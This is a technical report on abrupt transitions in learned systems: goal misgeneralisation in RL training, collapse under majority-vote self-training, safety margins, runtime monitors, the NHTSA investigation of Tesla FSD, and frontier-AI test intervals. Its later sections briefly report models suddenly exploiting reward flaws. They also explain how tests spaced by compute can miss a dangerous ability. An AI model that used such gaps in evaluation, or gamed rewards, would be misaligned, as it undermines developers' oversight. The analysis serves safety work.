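Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, used a simpler version of the corner game, with no inner walls, to follow how the goal develops. In a typical run, the mouse first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then headed reliably for the corner, picking up the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. It spent a long time in each stage and switched fairly quickly between them.

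Their theory describes an idealised learner that weighs every possible setting of the network after seeing n episodes. The learner concentrates on the region with the lowest value of

F = nG + λ ln n

where G is the regret and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. λ is low when many nearby settings of the weights give almost the same regret. A simple policy 1 with high regret loses out to a complex policy 2 with low regret once n reaches the value n* that satisfies

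n*/ln n* = (λ₂ − λ₁)/(G₁ − G₂)

If the complexities differ by 100 and the regrets by 0.1, n* is about 9,100 episodes. The odds between the two policies are exp(F₁ − F₂), so they swing from 9 to 1 in favour of the simple policy to 9 to 1 against it within about 50 episodes. This transition would be very sharp, but nobody has shown that ordinary training behaves like the idealised learner. The theorem also needs extra conditions, which hold for optimal policies if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. For a simple policy with high regret, such as policy 1, one condition still has to be checked case by case.

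Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 seeds at each combination of four values of α (0.4 to 0.7) and three discount factors (0.97 to 0.99). The random stage began early at every setting. The corner stage began later at higher discount factors, and sometimes never occurred. At a discount factor of 0.99 and an α of 0.6 or 0.7, every run went directly from random movement to the cheese. At a discount factor of 0.98 and an α of 0.7, only some runs skipped the corner stage.

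The discount factor matters because the randomly moving mouse wastes steps by pushing against walls. Ten wasted steps cut the return by 26% at a discount factor of 0.97 but by only 10% at 0.99, so moving efficiently towards the corner gains less at 0.99. A higher α also reduces this gain, because the corner is then less often the right place to go.

In 25 runs with an α of 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, the estimated complexity averaged 28 in the random stage, 126 in the corner stage and 329 in the final stage. This agrees with the theory's main prediction that complexity rises as regret falls. Elliott and colleagues chose that setting because it had the largest share of runs with both transitions, so the pattern may be less clear in other settings.

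The corner stage appeared even though at least 40% of the levels had the cheese placed at random, far above the 10% that standard training needed in the earlier study. Stopping the typical run at checkpoint 2,000 would have produced a mouse that sought the corner. An agent can therefore pursue the wrong goal temporarily during training, and how long it does so matters as well as the final outcome.

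### A critical number of problems

The most detailed comparison with physics concerns language models that train on their own majority vote. The model answers each problem several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one, so no one has to supply correct answers. Accuracy often improves at first but can then collapse until the model gives the same answer to everything. Other researchers had found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but led to collapse with 512 or more.

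Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this as a race. Suppose each of N problems has two possible answers, and the log-odds of one of them on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ is the strength of the sharing. (This λ has nothing to do with the complexity measure above.) In a language model, v could be a general liking for short answers. With three samples per problem, majority voting pushes the log-odds at an average rate proportional to

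F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of the answer. The push always favours the answer that is already ahead.

If half the problems favour each answer, their pushes on v cancel out. Random sampling soon upsets the balance slightly, and v moves a little towards one answer. While most problems have p between 21% and 79%, this shift strengthens the combined push on v, so the shift grows. The shift shrinks once the problems leave that range. Each problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, so with more problems, each one stays in that range for longer and the shared shift has more time to grow.

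By the time the problems are decided, the shift has grown by a factor of about e^Λ, where Λ = λ²N ln[F*/F(a)]. Collapse happens if it has become large enough to overturn the minority, which gives a critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

- δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the shift.
- λ is the strength of the sharing, so doubling it cuts N_c to about a quarter.
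- a is the initial confidence, in log-odds. A value of 0.5 means that each problem's preferred answer starts at 62%.
- F(a) is the push at that confidence, and F* is its largest possible value, about 0.096, which it reaches when p is 79%.

For a = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the logarithm in the denominator is 0.514 and Λ is 0.00514 × N. With 500 problems the shift grows 13-fold, and with 1,000 it grows about 170-fold.

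### How well the formula holds

In simulations with real sampling noise, Ding measured the order parameter as the size of the imbalance between the two answers, from 0 (evenly split) to 1 (the same answer to every problem). Changing λ and the initial confidence moved the critical number of problems from 60 to 8,740. When Ding plotted the results against Λ, the curves nearly coincided, with a transition close to Λ = 2.6, though the separate sweeps gave values between 2.1 and 3.6. The theory correctly predicts how the threshold moves, but the constant 2.6 comes only from the simulations.

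Near the threshold, runs with identical settings mostly ended up either balanced or collapsed, though some collapsed only partly. Models whose preferred answers began above 79% never collapsed, even at values of λ²N hundreds of times higher than those at which uncertain models did. In 288 such runs, the answer did not change on any problem.

However, the transition does not sharpen much as N grows. The chance of collapse rises from 0 to 1 as the number of problems increases by a factor of three or four. If the curves coincide when plotted against Λ, that factor must be about the same whether the critical number of problems is 60 or 8,740. Random variation in the starting imbalance can explain the width. If the imbalance follows a normal distribution, its size varies 13-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and to compensate, Λ must change by ln 13, or about 2.6, which is as large as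 the threshold.

The match was much weaker in a real network, though the basic mechanism held up well. In 924 runs, Ding trained small Transformers to judge whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. Ding built one version of the network so that almost nothing could push all its answers the same way, and none of its 168 runs collapsed. Restoring a strong shared push made 335 of 336 runs collapse.

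Ding could not locate the threshold from measurements of the network before it was trained by voting. Ding used these measurements to predict whether most runs would collapse in each of 154 combinations of settings and training-set size. The predictions were right in 71% of cases, slightly worse than the 73% from always predicting collapse, but they ranked the runs by risk fairly well, with an AUC of 0.87. In one network, the theory allowed almost no growth of the shared shift, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. The coupling strength changed during training in some networks, but this does not explain the errors in others. Ding has not tested the formula on a pretrained language model.

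### A range where the starting point decides

A natural defence against collapse is exploration, which means any training term that keeps the answers varied. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* takes the strength of exploration, c, as the control parameter and treats each problem separately. In the simplest case there are n possible answers, the reward is the chance that another sample agrees, and exploration pulls the probabilities towards an even spread. The logit (unnormalised log-probability) of answer i then changes at the rate

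pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ)

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities. If one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally, this rate is zero for every answer when

c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

For ten answers, an even spread is stable only when c is above 0.1 (1/n), and a policy with one dominant answer is stable only when c is below 0.278 (n/(4(n − 1))). Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting point. At c = 0.2, the formula has solutions at M = 24% and M = 76%. A leading answer that starts below 24% falls back to 10%, and one that starts above 24% climbs to 76%.

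The collapse shows hysteresis. Lowering c from a high value causes no collapse until c reaches 0.1, but reversing a collapse requires raising c to 0.278.

In language models, the researchers mainly tested a bonus for rare answers. Suppose seven of eight samples agree and one differs. The majority reward gives the seven a lead of 1 point. A bonus of strength b gives the eighth an advantage of b ln 7, which exceeds that lead if b is above 1/ln 7, or about 0.514. GRPO usually divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which here is 0.33. If the bonus is added after this division, it must overcome a lead of about 3 points instead of 1, and a collapsed policy needs a bonus strength of 1.554 to recover. A policy that still gives varied answers needs a strength of 1.375 to stay that way.

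| Test | Predicted threshold | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form mathematics, bonus before the division | 0.514 | 0.45 to 0.6 |
| Free-form mathematics, bonus after the division | 1.375 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Multiple choice, pull towards an even spread, recovery from collapse | 0.243 | At 0.243 or within one evaluation of it |

The mathematics runs used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, on 128 problems. At a bonus strength of 0.6, which lies between the two predicted thresholds, at most 2% of the problems counted had collapsed after 200 steps in each of six seeds with the bonus before the division, compared with 62% to 77% in each of five seeds with the bonus after it.

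These runs confirm the thresholds but not the hysteresis, because every run began with varied answers. For groups of eight, the predicted hysteresis range of 1.375 to 1.554 is also narrower than the gap between the tested strengths. Two smaller settings give better evidence of hysteresis. In a small network with 256 ordered actions, five seeds showed a range where varied and collapsed starts ended in different states. In the multiple-choice test with groups of 16 and 64, a collapsed model stayed collapsed at bonus strengths that kept a varied one from collapsing. For groups of 64, the two predicted thresholds are 0.78 and 1.95, so the range is wide enough to see.

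Preventing collapse lowered the model's accuracy on a single attempt but helped it solve more problems over repeated attempts. Compared with no bonus, a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced the share of correct individual answers from 48.1% to 36.5% and raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts from 56.1% to 71.0%.

### How the studies score on the four tests

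| Study | Sharper in larger systems | Two clusters | Depends on the start | Curves coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Elliott and colleagues | Not shown | Partly, as some runs skip a stage | Not shown | Not shown |
| Ding, simulations | Barely | Yes, with some partial collapses | Yes | Yes |
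| Ding, Transformer | Not shown | Not shown | Partly | No |
| *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* | Not shown | Yes, in the two smaller settings | Yes, in the two smaller settings | Thresholds match, full curves not compared |

The blank results for the first two studies do not mean that their changes were gradual. A researcher could test the merging example for hysteresis by training a large network until it learns to stop on the ramp, pruning it to a size at which networks trained from scratch merge, and then training it further. If it still stopped, its behavior would depend on its training history as well as its size.

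### Warning signs before the change

Pan and colleagues report that the transitions they found came with little warning. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they highlight had an AUC below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, where guessing would give 50%. Even a good detector of this kind would flag a policy only after it had changed, so it would be useful before deployment but could not predict a transition.

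When α is 1%, the mouse's ordinary training score barely shows the problem, because ignoring the cheese lowers the return by at most 1%. A separate score on the rare levels would show it clearly, but the designers would have to know which levels those are. Elliott and colleagues use a complexity measure that does not require this knowledge. It rose rapidly at the transitions, but they do not report a rise beforehand.

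When a model trains on majority votes, its reward for agreeing with itself is misleading because it climbs to nearly 100% while accuracy falls. The balance of answers across problems is more informative and can be measured without the correct answers. In Ding's simulations near the threshold, this balance determined the outcome within the first 100 of 300 passes through the data.

Even this measure can miss a failure. Ding added a reward for balancing the two answers across problems, and when the reward was strong enough, the Transformer stopped giving every problem the same answer. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the network settled on an arbitrary rule that split the problems evenly.

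For a single problem, the leading answer's share of the probability shows how close the model is to the boundary. In the example with ten answers, a c of 0.18 is enough to prevent collapse when that share is 20%. At 40%, c must be at least 0.27, and once the share reaches 50%, c must exceed the upper limit of 0.278. Preventing collapse therefore takes the least exploration early in training, before any sign of collapse appears in the results.

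## Safety margins when failure may be abrupt

When a failure gives little warning, the main protection is to stay well away from the conditions that cause it. If the four-legged robot's success rate falls to 50% at a friction coefficient of 0.30, and it works on floors that average 0.42, its safety margin is 0.12. Whether that is enough depends on how much the floors vary, how steeply the success rate falls, and how wrong the estimate of 0.30 might be.

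### Cliff edges in nuclear power plants

Nuclear engineers have had rules for abrupt failure for years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the term "cliff edge effect" for severely abnormal conditions that arise when a small deviation in a parameter abruptly moves a facility from one state to another. For example, a plant behind a sea wall stays dry as the water rises, then floods when the water comes over the top.

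The IAEA's design standard, *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), requires designers to show that they have allowed for uncertainty and that the plant has adequate margins to avoid cliff edge effects. Their probabilistic analysis must also give assurance that the design will prevent small deviations from causing large changes in the plant. If they cannot test an important component as fully as they would like, they must justify this and compensate, for example with conservative margins. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) proposes a full revision of the standard.

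Part of the standard comes from the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi. According to the IAEA's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024), the lessons included the importance of having margins against natural hazards worse than those the designers had planned for, and of keeping the layers of protection independent.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) explains that regulators set limits with a safety margin because engineers do not know exactly where damage begins. It also describes how that margin can disappear when operators raise a plant's power, extend its life or leave fuel in for longer. Each change meets the rules, but the combined effect can be larger than the sum of the separate ones. A learned policy could lose its margin in the same way when engineers fine-tune it, compress it and move it to new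 hardware.

### Two policies with the same boundary

Suppose two walking policies follow the logistic curve from the first section, and both reach 50% success at a friction of 0.30. One is gradual, with a transition width of 0.20, and the other is steep, with a width of 0.02. The friction of the floors they walk on is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

To get the overall failure rate, we multiply the failure rate at each friction by how often the robot meets that friction, and add the results.

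| | Gradual policy | Steep policy |
|---|---|---|
| Failures if the boundary is at 0.30 | 10% | 0.9% |
| Failures if the boundary is really at 0.35 | 22% | 8% |
| Success on a floor of exactly 0.42, boundary at 0.30 | 93% | Almost 100% |
| Mean friction needed for 1% failures, boundary at 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The steep policy is safer in both cases because it falls almost only on the rare floors near or below its boundary, while the gradual policy sometimes falls even on average floors.

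But an error in the estimated boundary increases the steep policy's failure rate by a larger factor. If the true boundary is at 0.35, the steep policy falls about nine times as often as the engineers expected, in one episode in 12 instead of one in 110, while the gradual policy's failure rate roughly doubles. The gradual policy's rate rises more in absolute terms, by 12 percentage points compared with about 7.

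The steep policy also gives less warning. In 100 trials on a floor of exactly 0.42, the gradual policy should fall about seven times, while the steep policy would almost certainly not fall at all. The same would be true if the steep policy's boundary were at 0.35, since it would then fail about once in five million trials on that floor. Engineers therefore cannot determine from tests under average conditions which of the two boundaries they have.

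### From the example to a procedure

For a steep policy, a short formula comes close to the full calculation. Let M be the margin, σ the standard deviation of the operating condition and Δ the transition width. The failure rate is roughly the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls more than M/S below its mean, measured in standard deviations, where

S = √(σ² + (0.41Δ)²)

The factor 0.41 converts a logistic transition width into a standard deviation. For the steep policy, S is 0.051 and M/S is 2.4, which gives 0.9%. Nearly all of S comes from variation between floors, so making the transition even steeper would barely reduce S.

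The formula treats the boundary as known. It would be tempting to add the uncertainty in the boundary to σ as well, but the two behave differently. The robot meets a new floor in each episode, while its boundary stays where it is. If the boundary is equally likely to be at 0.30 or 0.35, the steep policy's expected failure rate is between 4% and 5%, yet no actual robot would fail at that rate. It would fail either 0.9% or 8% of the time, and in the second case it would go on doing so. A cautious engineer plans for a boundary near the bad end of the plausible range:

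1. Freeze the policy and measure its boundary, its transition width and the standard error of the boundary, σ_b.
2. Compare the simulator with the real robot, and estimate how far the real boundary could lie from the simulated one, σ_s.
3. Move the boundary towards normal conditions by 1.645 × √(σ_b² + σ_s²). If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the true boundary is worse than this in only 5% of cases.
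4. Measure the conditions at the place of use, including their spread.
5. Choose an operating point at which the failure rate, calculated from the moved boundary, meets the target.
6. Repeat the measurements after any change to the policy, the robot or the site.

With σ_b = 0.01 and σ_s = 0.02, the allowance in the third step is 0.037 and the cautious boundary is 0.337. To keep failures at 1%, the steep policy now needs floors that average about 0.455, and the gradual one needs 0.57. If the steep policy stayed on floors averaging 0.42, it could fail in about 5% of episodes.

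Most of the allowance in this example comes from the simulator. Halving σ_b would take roughly four times as many simulated episodes and shrink the allowance only from 0.037 to 0.034, while halving σ_s would shrink it to 0.023. Once the simulated boundary is reasonably precise, a few days with the real robot are more useful than another million simulated steps.

A simulator can also be reliable for some quantities and not others. In their stunt-driving tests, Chandra Shekar and colleagues found that change in heading, slide angle and speed-adjusted spin rate matched between the simulated and real cars, but forces and body roll did not. An engineer could therefore take a provisional limit on sliding from that simulator but would need real measurements to set a limit on roll. Because the comparison used only two real turns, σ_s should be generous even for the quantities that matched.

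The weakest part of the procedure is its assumption that all these errors are normally distributed. This is reasonable for ordinary measurement errors but not for an oil spill or a badly modelled foot. For each such condition, engineers need either a specific test or a rule that keeps the robot away from it.

### What a run without failures proves

Engineers often support a margin with a clean test record. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a record is

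p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. The bound means that a policy with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. A single failure raises it to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

The calculation applies only to the conditions that the tests sampled. Suppose the steep policy passes 300 trials on a laboratory floor with a friction of exactly 0.42. The 1% bound is correct for that floor. But if the boundary is at 0.35, the policy will fail in 8% of episodes in a building where floor friction varies around the same average.

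Even a representative sample can go out of date. If the building's floors average 0.42 in summer and 0.36 in a wet winter, with the same spread, the steep policy's failure rate rises from 0.9% to about 12% and the gradual policy's from 10% to about 25%, although neither policy has changed.

Repeated trials in one place reveal little about how many other places are dangerous. Suppose a policy always fails on one floor in ten and never on the others, and engineers run 100 trials on each of three randomly chosen floors. There is a 73% chance that all 300 trials succeed. If they do, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of dangerous floors is still 63%, because the sample contains only three floors.

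The same number of trials supports a broader conclusion when they are run at the edge of the permitted range. If success never falls as friction rises, 300 trials without a failure at 0.35 bound the failure rate at 1% both at 0.35 and at every higher friction. A hidden band of failures at higher frictions would break that assumption, so it is best to keep some trials for random conditions inside the range. The bound does not apply below 0.35, because a policy with a steep boundary could pass every trial at 0.35 and fail nearly every one at 0.32.

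### Limits on where the policy may operate

Some protection has to work while the policy is running. The simplest kind is a limit on the operating domain, such as keeping the robot off floors with too little friction.

This kind of limit works especially well when the boundary is steep. If the robot can measure friction perfectly and refuses every floor with friction below 0.35, it turns down about 8% of floors. On the floors it accepts, the steep policy's failure rate drops from 0.9% to less than one in a million. If the boundary is really at 0.35, the limit still cuts that policy's failure rate from 8% to about 1.2%. The gradual policy's failure rate falls only from 10% to about 8%, because it also fails on floors with higher friction.

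The nuclear standard calls for safety limits, settings at which safety systems act, and limits for normal operation, along with deadlines for responding when the plant departs from them. For the robot, the safety limit could be the cautious boundary of about 0.34. The robot might stop automatically at 0.38 and plan routes only over floors above 0.40.

All of this requires someone to know about the condition before the policy encounters it. A warehouse manager can measure the floors in advance and close an aisle after a spill. Domain limits are much harder to apply to conditions that nobody has identified, such as a reflection that the network misclassifies as a hole, or to an opponent looking for a weakness.

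### How much time a monitor leaves

A monitor watches the system while it runs and raises an alarm or stops it. To be useful, it must act early enough for the response to finish before the failure.

Suppose the robot walks into a patch of water that gets deeper, so that friction falls by 0.02 per second. One monitor raises an alarm when the chance of success falls to 90%. The alarm comes five seconds before the 50% boundary for the gradual policy, at a friction of 0.40, but only half a second before it for the steep policy, at 0.31.

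A monitor that measures friction and raises the alarm at 0.40 gives both policies five seconds of warning. When failure is abrupt, monitoring the condition that causes it is therefore better than waiting for performance to drop.

The alarm setting depends on how long the robot takes to respond. If it needs two seconds to confirm the reading and stop, friction can fall by 0.04 in that time, so the alarm must sound at 0.337 + 0.04, or about 0.38. About a fifth of the floors in the example are more slippery than that, so the robot would often stop where it could have walked safely. People tend to switch off a monitor that does this every few minutes. If a foot goes straight from dry tile onto oil, a sensor in the foot can't give enough warning at any setting, so the robot would have to recognise the oil from a distance.

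Some abrupt failures have an early sign that a monitor could track, such as the slowly fading swings of the corridor robot in the theory section. But the sign can come too late to help, as with the two-step warning from the written records of Song and Cai's language-model agents.

Checks for broken parts do not catch a policy that fails on a surface it was never tuned for because, as Chandra Shekar and colleagues point out, nothing has malfunctioned. In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hardware and software faults, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that perform inadequately without any fault.

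### Tesla's monitor in poor visibility

The best-documented field case is an investigation of Tesla by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver remains responsible. Starting in mid-2021, Tesla dropped radar, relying on cameras alone, and added a "degradation detection system" meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

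NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. By the time it closed the evaluation in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in the crashes reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

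An alert at that stage is almost useless. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking, and the car needs about another 66 metres to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.7. The nuclear standard addresses the same problem by requiring designers to minimise the need for quick human action and to demonstrate that operators have enough time to decide and act.

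Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. It concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also says that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. NHTSA is concerned that both the original and updated detection systems fall short, and it is examining six more recent incidents.

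These crashes show that a monitor can miss the condition it was built to detect. If the monitor estimates visibility from the same camera images that FSD drives by, glare could disable the driving software and the warning together. Independent layers, the lesson from Fukushima, are meant to prevent this kind of shared weakness. The crashes do not show that FSD has a cliff, because nobody has published its success rate at successive levels of fog or glare. A list of crashes also cannot show how often the monitor worked, and the count may be too low because Tesla described limits in its data that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly.

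In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* asked for the measurements that a margin calculation would need. It asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, with the fog's density where known. It also asked for the time between an obstruction first coming into view and the system recognising it, and the times from recognition to the alert and to FSD handing back control.

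The investigation is now an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek (2026) describes this stage as the last before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the questions to 23 September. The August deadline still applied to the questions about detection distances and alert times. By early December, NHTSA had apparently announced neither a recall nor a closure.

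### Switching to a simpler controller

A monitor can hand control to a simpler controller that engineers understand better, instead of alerting a person. That controller might make a robot crouch or bring a car to a stop in its lane. This works only if the simpler controller can still recover from the state the system is in when it takes over.

Switching to a simpler controller after a disturbance often cannot prevent a failure. In the push tests by Banuş and colleagues, the conventional controller's threshold for leftward pushes was only about half that of the learned policies. After a push between the two thresholds, switching to the conventional controller would probably make a fall more likely. The simpler controller has to take over before the push, for instance by slowing the robot down in a crowded corridor.

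Some manoeuvres also have a point of no return. Chandra Shekar and colleagues note that once a car has begun to spin at a given reverse speed, a change of phase that comes too early or too late cannot be undone. Similarly, for any closing speed there is a distance below which braking cannot prevent the impact. An engineer therefore has to map two boundaries, one for the learned policy and one for the fallback, and place the switch where both controllers still work. If the learned policy fails steeply and the fallback has the smaller envelope, the fallback's boundary determines the margin.

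### Test intervals and buffers for general-purpose AI

Companies that build general-purpose AI models face a similar problem during training. They want to put stronger protections in place before a model can do something dangerous, such as give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Thorough tests for such abilities take weeks of work, so the companies test at intervals and leave a safety margin.

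AI developers usually measure the interval between safety tests in effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. All three companies have since revised these documents. Anthropic's October 2024 revision, for example, kept the fourfold threshold but lengthened the time limit to six months.

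Anthropic's first policy also aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model should set off the alarm at no more than a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model is just below the alarm level at one test and has almost four times as much effective compute at the next. That leaves a factor of 1.5 before the danger level, so training can continue while the testers finish.

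Testers do not know how much compute makes a model dangerous, so they cannot set the alarm in units of compute. They set it as a test score instead and assume that models will reach that score well before they become dangerous. If ability rises abruptly, the sixfold buffer may not exist.

Suppose the alarm threshold and the danger threshold are a factor of R apart in effective compute, and a test is run each time effective compute grows by a factor of k. If R is smaller than k, and the alarm threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the chance that no test falls between the two thresholds is 1 − ln R/ln k.

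| Gap between alarm and danger (R) | Tests at every 2-fold increase | Every 4-fold increase | Every 6-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 21% | 39% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 61% |
| 1.2 | 74% | 87% | 90% |

If the ability appears over a 20% increase in compute, even testing at the shortest interval usually misses the warning, and the model is already dangerous by the first test that detects anything. The table also overstates how well testing works, because it counts a test as successful even if it leaves no time to respond before the model becomes dangerous.

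Changes that involve little or no training can bypass the compute trigger. A new tool, a better prompt or a larger budget for reasoning can quickly shift a boundary, as permission to write a program did in the Tower of Hanoi tests.

### Are the buffers enough?

There is a reasonable case that safety margins are still useful when failure may be abrupt. A dangerous project, such as making a weapon, consists of many different tasks, and success over large mixed collections of tasks, such as METR's, changes gradually with task length. Testers can also base the warning threshold on easier tasks that a model should master first, and can fine-tune a test copy of the model to bring out abilities that ordinary users would not see.

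Most importantly, a company can test the finished model before releasing it. A good test will find an ability however suddenly it appeared during training. An abrupt change therefore matters mainly before that test, when the company's own staff or agents may be using the model and someone could steal its weights.

Average scores can hide separate skills that a model learns quickly, one by one. If only one step keeps the model from completing a project, learning that step could let it complete the whole project. An easier test also gives no warning if scores on it stay at chance until the model reaches a threshold, as they did on some of Du and colleagues' tests.

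Buffers based on a model's abilities are also of little use for detecting changes in how it uses those abilities. A sudden switch to exploiting a flaw in the reward, like those Pan and colleagues reported, might not change a model's scores on tests of dangerous knowledge.

A buffer of this kind is probably adequate for broad abilities that combine many skills, as long as the company also tests the final model. It is weak protection against single skills that complete a dangerous project and against changes in behaviour, because nobody has measured the relevant transition widths. Shortening the interval between tests helps only until the interval matches the width of the transition, so a company that suspects a steep transition should have the stronger protections in place before the test that might show they are needed.

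Companies could start measuring these widths with models they already have. If a test reveals a new ability, they can bisect the saved checkpoints to find where it appeared and record how much compute separated the first sign from full competence. The result would come too late for that model, but it would give a measured value of R for the next one.
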